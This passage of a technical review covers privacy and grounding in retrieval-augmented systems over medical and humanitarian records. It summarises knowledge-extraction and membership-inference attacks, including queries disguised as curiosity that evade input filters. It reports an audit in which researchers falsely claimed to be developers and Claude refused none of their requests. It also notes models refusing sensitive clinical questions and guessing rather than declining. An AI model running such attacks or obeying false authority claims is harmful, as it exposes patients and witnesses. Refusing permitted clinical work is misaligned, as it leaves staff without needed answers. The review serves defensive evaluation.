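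A doctor planning the man's discharge needs to know that he has suicidal thoughts. An answer that refers vaguely to his emotional well-being would score well for privacy, but the omission would be dangerous. HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard exempts disclosures to providers for treatment, though Guan and colleagues argue that contextual leakage breaches the standard.

The usefulness score doesn't penalize a model for leaving out sensitive facts, because the reference answers leave them out on purpose. The drop from 4.87 to 4.57 therefore doesn't reflect any harm caused when a doctor doesn't learn that the patient has nowhere to keep his injections cold. In the revised version, GPT-5-mini also marks the answers, including its own.

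The leak rate is more informative when the reader doesn't need the personal details, and the agency is closer to that situation than a hospital ward is. A test for the agency would need to specify who reads each answer, then list the facts that reader needs and those they shouldn't receive. For example, the officer needs to know that staff were afraid to travel at night, but a donor reading her report doesn't need to know that the staff member was a midwife. Scoring both lists would show whether a defence had reduced leaks only by making the answers useless.

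The benchmark has other limits. It uses case reports, which are tidier than real charts, and all the text is in English. The models received the relevant passages directly, as if the search had worked perfectly. Each conversation had only one question, whereas a real user can piece together details about someone over several. Contextual leakage is defined in terms of identifying people, but the scoring counts any sensitive fact that appears in an answer. Many patients use cocaine, so an answer that mentions it may be indiscreet without identifying anyone.

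### How far to trust the automated judge

All the leak rates above come from an automated judge, a small language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Guan and colleagues gave it an answer and an invented fact, and counted a leak if the model judged that the answer implied the fact. To check the model's judgements, they had people label 350 answers, 50 from each of seven models, all written under the privacy instruction.

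The columns for human and automated results appear to be swapped in the March version. For GPT-5-mini, one column amounts to 19 leaks in 50 answers and the other to 13. The reported accuracy implies that people and the automated judge disagreed on eight answers, so both must have flagged the same 12. The table gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of real leaks it caught, as 92.3%. That is 12 out of 13, so people must have found 13 leaks, but the table lists 13 as the judge's count. The arithmetic would also work if the column labelled sensitivity showed precision, the share of the judge's flags that were correct. But the revised version assigns the figures from the March version's human column to the judge, which supports the view that the columns were swapped.

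On that reading, people found 143 leaks in the 350 answers and the judge caught about 95 of them. It flagged 111 answers, about 16 of them wrongly. A judge that misses a third of the leaks will usually report rates that are too low. The size and direction of the error also varied from model to model:

| Model (50 answers each) | Leaks according to the judge | Leaks according to people |
|---|---|---|
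| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 26% |
| Llama3-70B | 26% | 36% |
| Qwen-Max | 34% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32% | 42% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 36% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 68% |

This undermines one of the benchmark's main findings. Guan and colleagues describe Med42-v2-70B as the most robust model because it had the lowest leak rate on the full test, and they suggest that medical training taught it confidentiality. But people found leaks in 56% of its answers and 20% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Even if the columns are read as printed, the figures are 36% and 14%. The sample of 50 answers is small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. A hospital that chose the medical model based on its automated score could easily have picked the one that leaks more.

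The judge is weak at recognising hints. One answer advised coordinating appointments with parole officers and programmes for people returning from prison. The human reviewers recognised that this disclosed a recent prison sentence, but the judge missed it because it was only implied. An answer that identified the midwife by her shifts and clinic would leak information in the same way.

The judge in the revised version catches 90.7% of leaks (its sensitivity). Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, is 75.3%. These figures imply a precision of about 64%, so more than a third of its flags are false. The old judge undercounted leaks and the new one probably overcounts them, so any leak rate should be reported alongside a sample checked by people.

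### Deliberate extraction of stored text

Extraction means getting the system to reproduce the documents behind its answers. If the agency enforces permissions during the search, an officer gains little from extraction because she could have opened the documents anyway. The danger is greater when people are allowed to query an archive but not read it, as with a public chatbot built on restricted files, or when someone has stolen an account.

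Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, ran six attacks against four defences on four collections, including medical consultations and company emails. One measure was the share of retrieved passages that were new to the attacker, since an attacker who keeps getting the same passages learns little. Without defences, 60.9% of the passages the most productive attack retrieved were new. A minimum relevance score, which stops the search from returning passages that only loosely match the question, cut that share to 24.0%.

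Most of the attacks openly ask the model to copy its source text, and a filter that screens incoming questions for such requests blocked most of these. One attack uses questions that look like ordinary curiosity, and the filter had no effect on it. Under the minimum relevance score, this attack's share of new passages rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, perhaps because the threshold removed some of the repeats. The attack extracts less of the original text because the model paraphrases instead of copying, but a good paraphrase of a displaced person's testimony may be just as dangerous for her.

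Telling the model to summarise its sources reduced copying in every attack. Raising the minimum relevance score even higher stopped nearly all extraction, but the search then also missed many passages that ordinary users needed. Qi and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old. The commercial models copied more text than the open ones when an attacker told them to, apparently because they were better at following instructions, so newer models won't necessarily be safer.

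*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) gives hospitals a good reason to search their notes rather than train a model on them. The researchers further trained a model on a billion tokens of notes from family doctors in the US. When they prompted it only with demographic details that anyone could look up, it revealed very little. When they gave it details that a billing clerk or a relative might know (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice), it reproduced text from its training data word for word in 95.9% of its outputs.

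With the same information, the model's outputs also separated patients with a record of abortion from those without. In a randomly chosen pair, one with such a record and one without, the outputs would rank the patient with the record higher 91% of the time. For HIV, the figure was 82%. However, 36% of the text that matched the patient's notes was standard template wording, so a measure that counts every copied phrase as a leak exaggerates the harm.

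### Finding out whether a document is in the archive

The mere presence of a document in an archive can reveal personal information, even to someone who never sees its contents. A file in an HIV clinic's archive suggests that the patient has HIV, and a transcript in the agency's archive shows that the midwife spoke to the agency. Testing whether an archive contains a particular document is called membership inference. It works because a system tends to answer questions about a document more accurately when it can retrieve that document (*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026).

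Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, showed that such a test can be done quickly with five ordinary-looking questions per document, which together cost a small fraction of a cent. They used three public collections of scientific and medical text, each with 1,000 documents inside the archive and 1,000 outside it. In the best result, a stored document scored higher than an absent one 99.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

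A more practical measure is the share of stored documents the test identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of the absent ones. That share ranged from 31% to 91%, depending on the model and the collection. Even at 91%, a positive result is less conclusive when few of the candidates are in the archive. Suppose an official holds 1,000 statements and the agency has ten of them. The test would correctly flag about nine, but it would also flag about ten that the agency doesn't have.

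The tester must already hold a copy of the document, which rules out most strangers. But an interpreter who kept a recording could still run the test, as could an official who confiscated a written statement and wants to know whether the agency received it. In a cruder version that needs no document, a person asks whether anyone on the night shift at the east clinic spoke to the evaluators, and a helpful system may answer.

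This creates a conflict with grounding. In the test, "I don't know" counts as evidence that a document is absent, so a system that reliably declines when its records don't contain the answer reveals more about what they do contain. The agency has to rely mainly on limiting who can query the system, because it shouldn't have the system make up answers to confuse an attacker.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect the test while it was running. GPT-4, asked to spot suspicious questions, caught 6% to 26% of them. A specialised detector caught 45% to 99%, but it also flagged 52% to 88% of innocent questions, because people genuinely interested in a document also ask several specific questions about it. Adding random noise to the answers reduced an older membership test to little better than guessing, but the new test still ranked documents correctly 84% to 92% of the time, so a vendor who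 has tested a defence only against older attacks may overestimate how well it works.

### Vectors and conversation logs

Attackers who get hold of the stored vectors can learn from them without reconstructing the original wording. With the same embedding model, they can search the vectors by meaning, as the system does, but without a permission check.

A chatbot's conversation log can be more sensitive than the documents it draws on. Madrid-García and Rujas (2026), in *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, examined a public chatbot for patients with a particular disease, which they don't name. It answered from eight documents, mostly educational material and scientific articles, so a privacy review of the documents alone would have found little to worry about. But anyone could read the 1,000 most recent conversations without logging in, including patients' questions, the answers and the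 times. The conversations covered several months and languages. The chatbot's published description said that it did not store chat histories.

The conversations contained no direct identifiers, but people ask such chatbots things they would hesitate to ask a doctor. While a visitor was typing, the site fetched earlier users' questions as suggestions, so some of those questions reached other people through normal use. Anyone could also retrieve the full text of the eight documents, their vectors and the system's configuration.

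Finding these problems took little expertise. Madrid-García and Rujas used Claude Opus 4.6 on a consumer subscription to suggest where to look. They falsely told it that they were the chatbot's developers, and it refused none of their requests. After confirming each finding by hand with a web browser's built-in tools, they reported the problems in April 2026. The site went offline while repairs began.

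The chatbot's answers showed no sign of any of this. It generally deflected when the auditors asked for its internal instructions, but the site was already sending those instructions to the browser with every question. An evaluation that scored only the answers, as MedPriv-Bench does, could have rated this chatbot well. The audit covered one deployment, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

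### What each defence stops and what it costs

The defences work on different routes, so an organisation will usually need more than one.

| Defence | What it reduces | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction | Needless detail in answers | Details that seem relevant to the question | Very little |
| 100-word limit | Needless detail in answers | Membership tests, exposed logs | Details the reader may need |
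| Output filter | Facts on a prepared list | Hints, and facts nobody listed | False alarms, and work on the list |
| High minimum relevance score | Extraction in bulk | At moderate settings, ordinary-looking questions | Useful passages that the search drops |
| Differential privacy | The influence of any one record | Facts that many records share | Answers that depend on one record |
| Server-side controls | Exposed logs, vectors and settings | Anything in the answer itself | Staff time and outside audits |

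Server-side controls should come first, since the worst exposure described here involved no attack on the model. Madrid-García and Rujas recommend keeping instructions and settings on the server, requiring a login for every route to stored data, and sending the browser only the answer and safe citations. They also advise logging only what is necessary, encrypting the logs, setting a deletion date, and having an independent team test the system before launch. These are ordinary web security measures that mainly require staff time, which small organisations may not have budgeted for if they built their chatbot quickly from free components.

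Limiting the number of questions per user slows bulk extraction but would do little against a membership test that needs five questions. Limiting the length of answers wouldn't help much against that test either, because Nguyen and colleagues budgeted for answers of 100 tokens, which is less than 100 words.

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. The revised MedPriv-Bench judge is fast enough to do this, taking about 0.06 seconds per answer. If 40 of every 100 answers contain a leak and the judge performs as it did in testing, it would stop about 36 of the leaking answers and about 20 harmless ones. Users would receive the other 44, of which about four would still leak. The larger difficulty is that the judge needs a list of facts to look for. The benchmark's researchers had this list because they invented the facts, but the agency would have to go through 650 transcripts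 and decide what is sensitive in each.

Another option is to train the model to disclose less. Guan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model, Med42-v2-8B, on some of their reference answers. Averaged over three training runs, the share of invented facts it disclosed fell from 72.8% to 46.5%, and its usefulness rose from 3.87 to 4.12. The larger changes they report, to 38.9% and 4.25, come from the best run. Part of the gain in usefulness may also come from the model learning to write in the style of the answers that define the marking scheme.

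### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect what the system releases. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two collections that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S, given the first collection) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given the second collection).

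The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the midwife's transcript is in the archive. With ε = 1, an answer can't raise that estimate above about 2.7%. With ε = 10, an answer could in principle raise the estimate above 99%, so a budget of 10 guarantees very little. Actual attacks may achieve much less than this limit.

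Each answer uses some of the budget. In the simplest accounting the amounts add up, so 20 answers at ε = 0.5 use a total of ε = 10. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, warns that a budget certified for one answer doesn't cover a series of them, and that the same ε can mean different things depending on what it protects. If it protects single documents and the midwife appears in three, the ε that limits what someone can learn about her is three times as large. A buyer should therefore ask how many questions the stated budget covers, and whether it protects a document or a person.

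*ScoreShield* (2026) describes a common method in which the model works from each retrieved document separately. The system combines the resulting predictions for the next word and adds random noise, so that a word supported by only one document is unlikely to be chosen. In published tests, this kind of protection preserved some of the benefit of retrieval. The system in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) consistently beat a model with no retrieval once the privacy budget reached 2. *Private-RAG* (2025) did so over 100 questions with a total budget of 10.

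Outperforming a model with no retrieval is a low bar for the agency, because such a model knows nothing about the east clinic. Even so, a method with strong privacy can fail to meet it. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) compares several methods on a collection of company emails, using GPT-2, a very old model, and measures text quality by perplexity, where lower is better. Ordinary retrieval scored 2.87 and leaked 13 items under repeated questioning, while the model with no retrieval scored 3.31 and leaked none. One differentially private method scored 42.17 at ε = 1 and 4.22 at ε = 5, both worse than no retrieval. At ε = 10 it scored 2.96 and still leaked nothing, and at ε = 20 it leaked two items. The method was therefore worth using only at privacy budgets where the formal guarantee is weak.

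Guan and colleagues tested a different version, which randomises the choice of each word as the model writes. It cut the share of facts disclosed by Med42-v2-8B from 72.8% to 20.5%, more than training did, but the usefulness score fell from 3.87 to 3.03. The privacy budget applies to each token, so the total grows with the length of the answer.

The more basic problem with differential privacy is that many questions are answered by a single record. Only one transcript mentions the threats at the checkpoint, so a method that hides the influence of any one transcript will tend to hide the threats too. Differential privacy makes even less sense when a doctor asks about one patient, because the whole answer should depend on that patient's chart. It is better suited to questions about patterns, such as which problems health workers across the district mention most often.

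Systems can also save budget across many questions, but with drawbacks. *ScoreShield* describes an approach in which each record takes part only until its own budget runs out. After that, answers would leave the record out, and users might not know. Another approach uses the budget once, to create a synthetic collection that imitates the real one, and then allows unlimited questions. The agency could let outside researchers explore such a collection for broad patterns, but its documents would be invented, so nobody could trace a citation to something a real person had said.

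## Tying each answer to the record, and declining when the record is silent

A citation may lead to a real document that does not support the sentence citing it. Retrieval gives the model passages from the record, but they may not contain the answer, and the model can answer without relying on them.

### Why retrieval does not guarantee support

The search may miss the relevant passage. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* tested nine models on 508 questions about real Stanford patients, whose charts typically held hundreds of notes. It scored each answer by the share of facts it included from a reference answer that doctors had checked. The best combination of model and method for choosing notes, Claude Opus 4.7 reading the most recent ones, included 78% of those facts, and the worst included 28%. In a sample of 50 answers, 99.2% of the facts were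 faithful to the chart, which suggests that the models omitted facts much more often than they invented them.

The omission figures are somewhat harsh, because most of these questions have more than one reasonable answer. When the team scored answers to 87 of the questions against whichever valid interpretation fit each answer best, the average score rose by 12 percentage points. Newer models may also do better.

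Answers that drew on several hospital visits contained fewer of the reference facts than other answers did, whichever method was used. The gap was 12 points when the model read recent notes, 13 points when software searched by meaning, and 20 points when the model ran its own repeated searches. That last version could search only by keyword, so a better search tool might change the result.

A passage can also be relevant but insufficient. Suppose the search returns only the sentence in the June evaluation that dates the end of night deliveries to March. It closely matches the programme officer's question but doesn't explain why the deliveries stopped. A model trained to be helpful may fill the gap with a plausible reason, such as a staff shortage.

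Misleading passages can make a model answer badly even when the right passage is among them. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on questions about disasters under three conditions: no passage, the right passage alone, and the right passage mixed with four plausible but unhelpful ones. Performance fell sharply in the mixed condition, and even the strongest models did worse. An agency can run the same comparison on its own system to see whether it needs to filter search results better. Better filtering should help if the model answers well from the right passage alone but badly from the mixture, but it won't help much if the model fails in both conditions.

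Documents may also conflict or be out of date. In hospitals, staff often copy text from old notes into new ones, so a finding from 2019 can appear under this year's date. One question in the Stanford benchmark asked for a patient's latest bone marrow biopsy. Claude Opus 4.7 contradicted itself about whether the biopsy existed when it read the recent notes, but found the right report when software searched for relevant passages first. It helps if the system supplies the date and author of each passage. The agency can also instruct the model to report disagreements instead of choosing one account. For the east clinic, a good answer would attribute the generator explanation to the evaluators and the safety explanation to a member of staff, and mention that the service had evidently resumed by August.

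Finally, the model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the record. This is hard to notice when the answer is correct, and it can lead to serious errors when the record describes an exception, such as a clinic that doesn't follow the national schedule.

### When retrieval helps and when it hurts

In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 invented consultations about the iodine-based fluids that hospitals inject before some CT scans. A small model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, answered them with and without passages from medical guidelines. A radiologist found hallucinations in 8% of the answers written without the passages and in none of those written with them. For example, for a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, the model recommended 5 to 10 mL of fluid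 without the passages and 22.5 to 30 mL with them.

Even with zero errors in 100 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. Three larger commercial models also made no such errors, even without retrieval, so retrieval may have mostly compensated for the small model's limited knowledge.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, found that the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% when the model was given retrieved passages. Eighteen medical experts assessed answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US medical licensing exams. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 answered each question first without retrieved passages and then with 16 from medical literature and reference works.

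The problem came largely from the search. Only 22% of the passages it returned were relevant, and for 31% of the questions it returned no relevant passages. GPT-4o also selected poorly from the results, citing an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and only 1.8 relevant ones per answer. When Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the search queries, retrieval became useful again. On one set of exam questions, Llama's accuracy rose 12 points above its score without retrieval.

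These results are consistent if retrieval mainly helps models that can't already answer the question without it. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, offers some support for this. Retrieval lowered the score of a model with 4 billion parameters by only 0.01, but lowered that of a model with 33 billion by 0.10. The paper's explanation is that a large model already contains most of the medical knowledge it needs, so the extra text mainly interferes with its answers. The system's developers still argue for retrieval because it lets a clinician check each claim against a cited guideline.

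Unlike medical literature, the agency's private records aren't in any model's training data, so the agency needs retrieval to answer questions such as why the east clinic stopped night deliveries. It should use retrieval despite these results, but they are a good reason to measure how many of the retrieved passages are relevant before blaming the model for bad answers.

### Grounding as four separate steps

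A single score for a finished answer doesn't show where it went wrong. ArchEHR-QA, a competition for research teams, splits the work into four steps and scores each one. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) built the original dataset, described in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, by matching questions that people had posted on a public health forum to de-identified hospital notes about similar cases. They sometimes edited a detail in the question to fit the note, such as changing "mother" to "father". Clinicians then helped label every sentence in the note excerpts as essential, supplementary or not relevant, and wrote reference answers.

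In one case, someone asks why surgeons operated on their 59-year-old father's aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. The system must first turn a rambling post into a short question, such as "Why did they perform the emergency salvage repair on him?" It must then select the two sentences that record the rupture and the emergency operation, and write an answer of at most 75 words. Finally, it must link each sentence of a separate answer, written by a clinician, to the evidence for it.

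The 2026 edition has 167 cases, 20 for development and 147 for testing (Irankhah and Fodeh, 2026, *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*). The table gives the best test results, as listed in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026).

| Step | How the organisers score it | Test cases | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question in at most 15 words | Average of four measures of similarity to a clinician's version | 47 | 31.2 |
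| Select the essential sentences | F1 against human labels | 47 | 63.7 |
| Answer in at most 75 words | Average of six text measures, mostly of similarity to a clinician's answer | 47 | 36.3 |
| Link a clinician's answer to its evidence | F1 against human links | 147 | 81.5 |

F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The winning system for evidence selection, built by Majeedi and colleagues, had a precision of 60.2% and a recall of 67.6%, for an F1 score of 63.7. It missed about a third of the essential sentences. Of every 100 sentences it selected, about 60 were essential, 18 supplementary and 22 irrelevant.

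A simple baseline for these scores is a program that selects every sentence. About a quarter of the sentences in the original dataset were essential, so this program would have a precision of about 26%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 41. A perfect score isn't realistic, because people disagree about which sentences are essential. When clinicians reviewed the first set of labels, they agreed with 77.1% of them. A second reviewer then agreed with 84.7% of the revised labels.

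The scores for interpreting and answering mostly measure similarity to a clinician's text, so they don't mean that about a third of the outputs were correct. A correct answer in different words can score badly. Measures based on shared words can also score a wrong answer well, since changing "had ruptured" to "had not ruptured" leaves most of the words the same.

The sample answer that Soni and Demner-Fushman print for the aneurysm case shows what such measures can miss. The model wrote that surgeons operated to save the man's life after his heart had stopped twice during the operation. It cited the correct sentence for the two cardiac arrests but presented them as a reason for starting the surgery, though they happened during it. The clinician's reference answer isn't fully grounded either, because it includes a remark about how serious aneurysms are, which is reasonable medical background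 but doesn't appear in the note.

Linking evidence has the highest score partly because it is an easier task. The system links evidence to an answer a clinician has already written, so the score doesn't show how well it would cite its own answers. Every case also comes with a short excerpt, averaging about 26 sentences in the original dataset, so the system doesn't have to search hundreds of notes for it.

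Irankhah and Fodeh pooled the sentences that several models selected on the 20 development cases. Keeping only the sentences that a majority of runs chose gave 73% precision and 42% recall, while keeping every sentence that any run chose gave 65% precision and 64% recall. The inclusive rule seems better for the agency, because a later step can discard an irrelevant sentence but can't recover a missing one, such as the sentence about the threats at the checkpoint.

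Writing the answer before choosing the evidence can help. Soni and Demner-Fushman tested three models and got the best results from each when it wrote an answer first and added citations afterwards. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, came third in evidence selection with a related method. Their model drafts several answers with citations, then classifies a sentence as essential only if the drafts would lose their support without it. They argue that judging which sentences an answer relies on is easier than judging relevance in the abstract.

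Their final answers were about as long as the clinicians' but 3.2 school grades harder to read. Patients who don't understand an answer can't check it against their notes.

### A test on humanitarian reports

The best comparable evidence from aid work is *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025), from the ISI Foundation in Turin. The researchers built a system that turns a week's documents about a crisis into a report, and tested it on 1,117 documents about 13 events, including floods in Afghanistan and the conflict in Sudan. About 40% of the wider collection they drew on came from ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, and much of the rest from news outlets.

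The software splits the documents into four-sentence paragraphs and groups them by topic. GPT-4o writes questions about each group, and Gemini 2.5 Flash filters out the unsuitable ones. A search then finds paragraphs relevant to each remaining question, and Gemini writes an answer with citations.

People rated ten answers for each event, 130 in all, and judged 86.3% of them relevant to the question. They also checked 983 claims and 1,146 citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement, and citation recall is the share of statements that have supporting citations. An invented answer shows the difference:

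- "Night deliveries stopped in March" cites the June evaluation, which supports it.
- "The generator had failed" cites the June evaluation, which supports it, and the August displacement report, which doesn't mention the generator.
- "The agency has ordered a new one" cites the June evaluation, which mentions no order.

Two of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 50%. Two of the three statements have support, so recall is 67%. Deleting the last statement and the stray citation would raise both scores to 100%, but the answer would still leave out the checkpoint.

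In the ISI test, citation precision was 76.3% and recall was 76.4% when only full support counted. Including partial support raised each by about 6 points. Decostanzi and colleagues write that about 86% of claims and citations had at least partial support, but the figures in their results table add up to about 82%.

The average answer contained about 7.6 claims, so a reader can expect nearly two per answer to lack full support. If errors were spread at random, only about 13% of answers would have full support for every claim. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Even so, anyone who plans to act on an answer should open every citation that matters to the decision.

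Decostanzi and colleagues classified 4.3% of the citations as unnecessary, a less serious error that mostly wastes the reader's time. Another 4.5% supported a claim only by inference, 5.1% were incorrect, and 3.0% involved invented content. The humanitarian experts who compared this system with two others didn't rate any of the three especially highly for reliability.

The questions were also easier than real ones. The software generated them from the same documents it later searched, so the answer was usually in them. A programme officer doesn't know what the documents contain and will more often ask about something they don't cover. Because the raters checked only what the answers stated, a reader still has to look for omissions and for newer documents that change the answer.

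### What a supporting citation leaves open

A citation can support a statement even though the model never used the cited passage. Kim and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-4o's answers, where 95.2% of statements citing irrelevant passages were still factually correct, compared with 97.1% of those citing relevant ones. GPT-4o evidently drew many of these facts from its training and cited whatever passage was available.

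Some systems choose the final citations after the model has written the answer. The ISI system does this to correct bad citations. It compares each claim with the retrieved passages and scores every match as

0.8 × word overlap + 0.2 × similarity between the passage and the question.

Word overlap here is the number of words that the claim and the passage share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. For the claim "Night deliveries stopped after the generator failed in March", the passage "Night deliveries continued after the generator failed in March" contradicts the claim but shares eight of the ten different words, so its overlap is 0.8, which adds 0.64 to the score. The passage "Births after dark ended when the power supply broke down that spring" supports the claim but shares only two of 19 words, which adds about 0.08. Even a perfect match with the question would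 add only another 0.2, so the formula would rank the contradicting passage higher.

Matching citations to an answer after the model has generated it can be acceptable, because a reader who only wants to know whether the record supports a statement doesn't need to know how the model produced it. The source of the statement matters more when staff need to predict how the system will behave. If a fact came from the model's training rather than the document, correcting the document may not correct the answer.

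Staff can test whether an answer comes from the record by changing a fact in a copy of it. If they change the generator failure from March to April and the answer still gives March, the model got the date from somewhere else, either its memory or another document. They can also delete the cited passage and ask again. Majeedi et al. and Arvan et al. instead ask a model whether an answer would lose support without a given sentence. This takes less work, but it relies on the model's judgement about something that could be tested directly.

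A true extract can also mislead without its context. One question in the Stanford benchmark was about the pancreatitis history of a patient who had come to hospital with stomach pain. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported alcohol-related episodes in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out two later admissions, in June and August 2022, when the patient had normal levels of lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis. The record supported every statement in the answer, but a doctor could easily have concluded that the pain was another attack of pancreatitis.

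Interview excerpts are especially easy to misread out of context because their meaning depends on who is speaking and how they know. If a witness says "People told me the guards took money, but I never saw it", the words "the guards took money" are a serious accusation on their own. The agency can reduce the risk by storing the speaker, date and section heading with each passage, and by having each citation open the surrounding text instead of just the matching words. The ISI reports show the original paragraph, the document's title and a link to the full source, which is a reasonable minimum.

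### Displacement figures that don't add up

Numbers lose their context most easily, as displacement figures show. One common figure counts displacements during a year (a flow), while another counts the people living in displacement on the last day of the year (a stock). Both often appear in reports as "people displaced".

Suppose 10,000 displaced people are living in the agency's district on 1 January. During the year there are 6,000 new displacements, of which 1,000 are second moves by people who had already fled once. Another 4,500 people return home for good. If nobody else enters, leaves, is born or dies, the number still displaced on 31 December is

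10,000 + (6,000 − 1,000) − 4,500 = 10,500.

Suppose an officer asks how many people were displaced in a given year, and the records contain two figures. The first, 6,000, counts some people twice, and the second, 10,500, includes people who fled years earlier. A citation check would pass either figure because each appears in a document. A model asked for a total might even add them, but the sum of 16,500 is meaningless. A good answer gives both figures with their dates and explains what each one counts.

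Double counting is harder to spot. Suppose a May report estimates that 3,000 people fled two villages, and a June report counts 2,200 new arrivals at a camp. If 1,800 of the arrivals came from those villages, the reports cover 3,000 + 2,200 − 1,800 = 3,400 people, not 5,200. If nobody knows the overlap, the total could be anywhere from 3,000 (all the arrivals came from the villages) to 5,200 (none did). The system should report that range or keep the figures separate. If two documents repeat the same government estimate, they don't confirm each other.

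The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), which compiles global figures on people displaced within their own countries, publishes both flows and stocks. Its flow figures count movements, so a person who flees twice can be counted twice. IDMC's experts compare sources and look for overlaps before they publish an estimate. An agency that lets a model add up figures from raw reports skips these checks. The agency should use checked totals where they exist and have someone who knows the district review any new totals.

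### Testing whether the system declines

Declining to answer matters most when the search returns something close to an answer. In the ISI test, irrelevant answers typically came when the documents didn't contain enough information. The model would often write that the sources gave no clear answer, then speculate anyway. A program that searches for phrases like "the sources do not provide" would wrongly count such an answer as declining.

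To test whether the model declines when it should, the agency needs questions that its records can't answer. Staff can take an answerable question and remove every document that answers it, or ask about something that never happened, such as why the east clinic closed its pharmacy when the pharmacy has always been open. The most useful questions are ones the records almost answer. For example, if the records count home births in a neighbouring district but not in this one, the model might give the neighbouring district's number when asked about this one. The question writers must search the whole collection, because a single overlooked report can contain the answer.

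The test also needs answerable questions, because a system that always declines would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose the agency tries two settings on 70 answerable questions and 30 unanswerable ones:

| | Cautious setting | Eager setting |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 52 | 60 |
| Answerable questions answered wrongly | 4 | 8 |
| Answerable questions declined | 14 | 2 |
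| Unanswerable questions answered anyway | 3 | 18 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 27 | 12 |

The cautious setting answers 59 of the 100 questions (its coverage) and gets 7 of those wrong. The eager setting answers 86 and gets 26 wrong, so it gives 8 more correct answers and 19 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 42% (8/19) of the benefit from a correct one, which seems unlikely when the subject is a medicine or an asylum claim.

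If a wrong answer does w times as much harm as a correct one does good, and declining does neither harm nor good, the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w). This threshold is 80% when w = 4 and falls to zero when w = 0, so the system should always guess if wrong answers do no harm.

Many tests in effect set w to zero, so a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) asked models 28 true-or-false questions about preventing heart infections after dental work, and marked uncertainty and refusals as incorrect. This scoring rewards a model for guessing when it doesn't know the answer, so a high score is little evidence of whether the model would tell a dentist that it doesn't know.

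Current models differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer a factual question correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

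The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but its test supplies no documents, so it measures guessing from memory. A model that guesses freely on that test might still decline when it has five passages about the east clinic and none gives the number of home births. The rate also doesn't account for how much a model knows. Out of 100 questions, a model that knows 80 answers and guesses on half of the rest makes 10 errors, while one that knows 30 and guesses on 11% of the rest makes about 8. The figures are useful for choosing which models to try, but the agency still has to test those models on its own documents.

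Models sometimes decline because the content is sensitive, even when the record is not silent. Arvan and colleagues found eight cases in which a model persistently declined for this reason when dealing with clinical content. Questions about sexual violence or suicide could trigger the same response, and aid workers and doctors often need these answered most. Staff should count such refusals separately, because adding documents won't fix them.

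When the system finds no evidence of something, it should not say that the thing didn't happen. Failing to find a passage about threats doesn't justify the answer "There were no threats against staff". "I found no mention of threats in the documents you can open" is accurate even if the transcripts are restricted or the search missed them. In a hospital, the same distinction applies between "no allergy recorded" and "no allergies". The system can also answer the part of a question it has evidence for. If the officer asks when the night service stopped and how many women gave birth at home as a result, it can tell her that the service stopped in March, cite the source, and say that it found no count of home births.

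## Testing before use

Published error rates come from other organisations' records, questions and models, so the agency needs its own figures before its staff rely on the system. Copying the method of a typical study won't be enough, because most researchers test only part of what can go wrong.

### What researchers usually test

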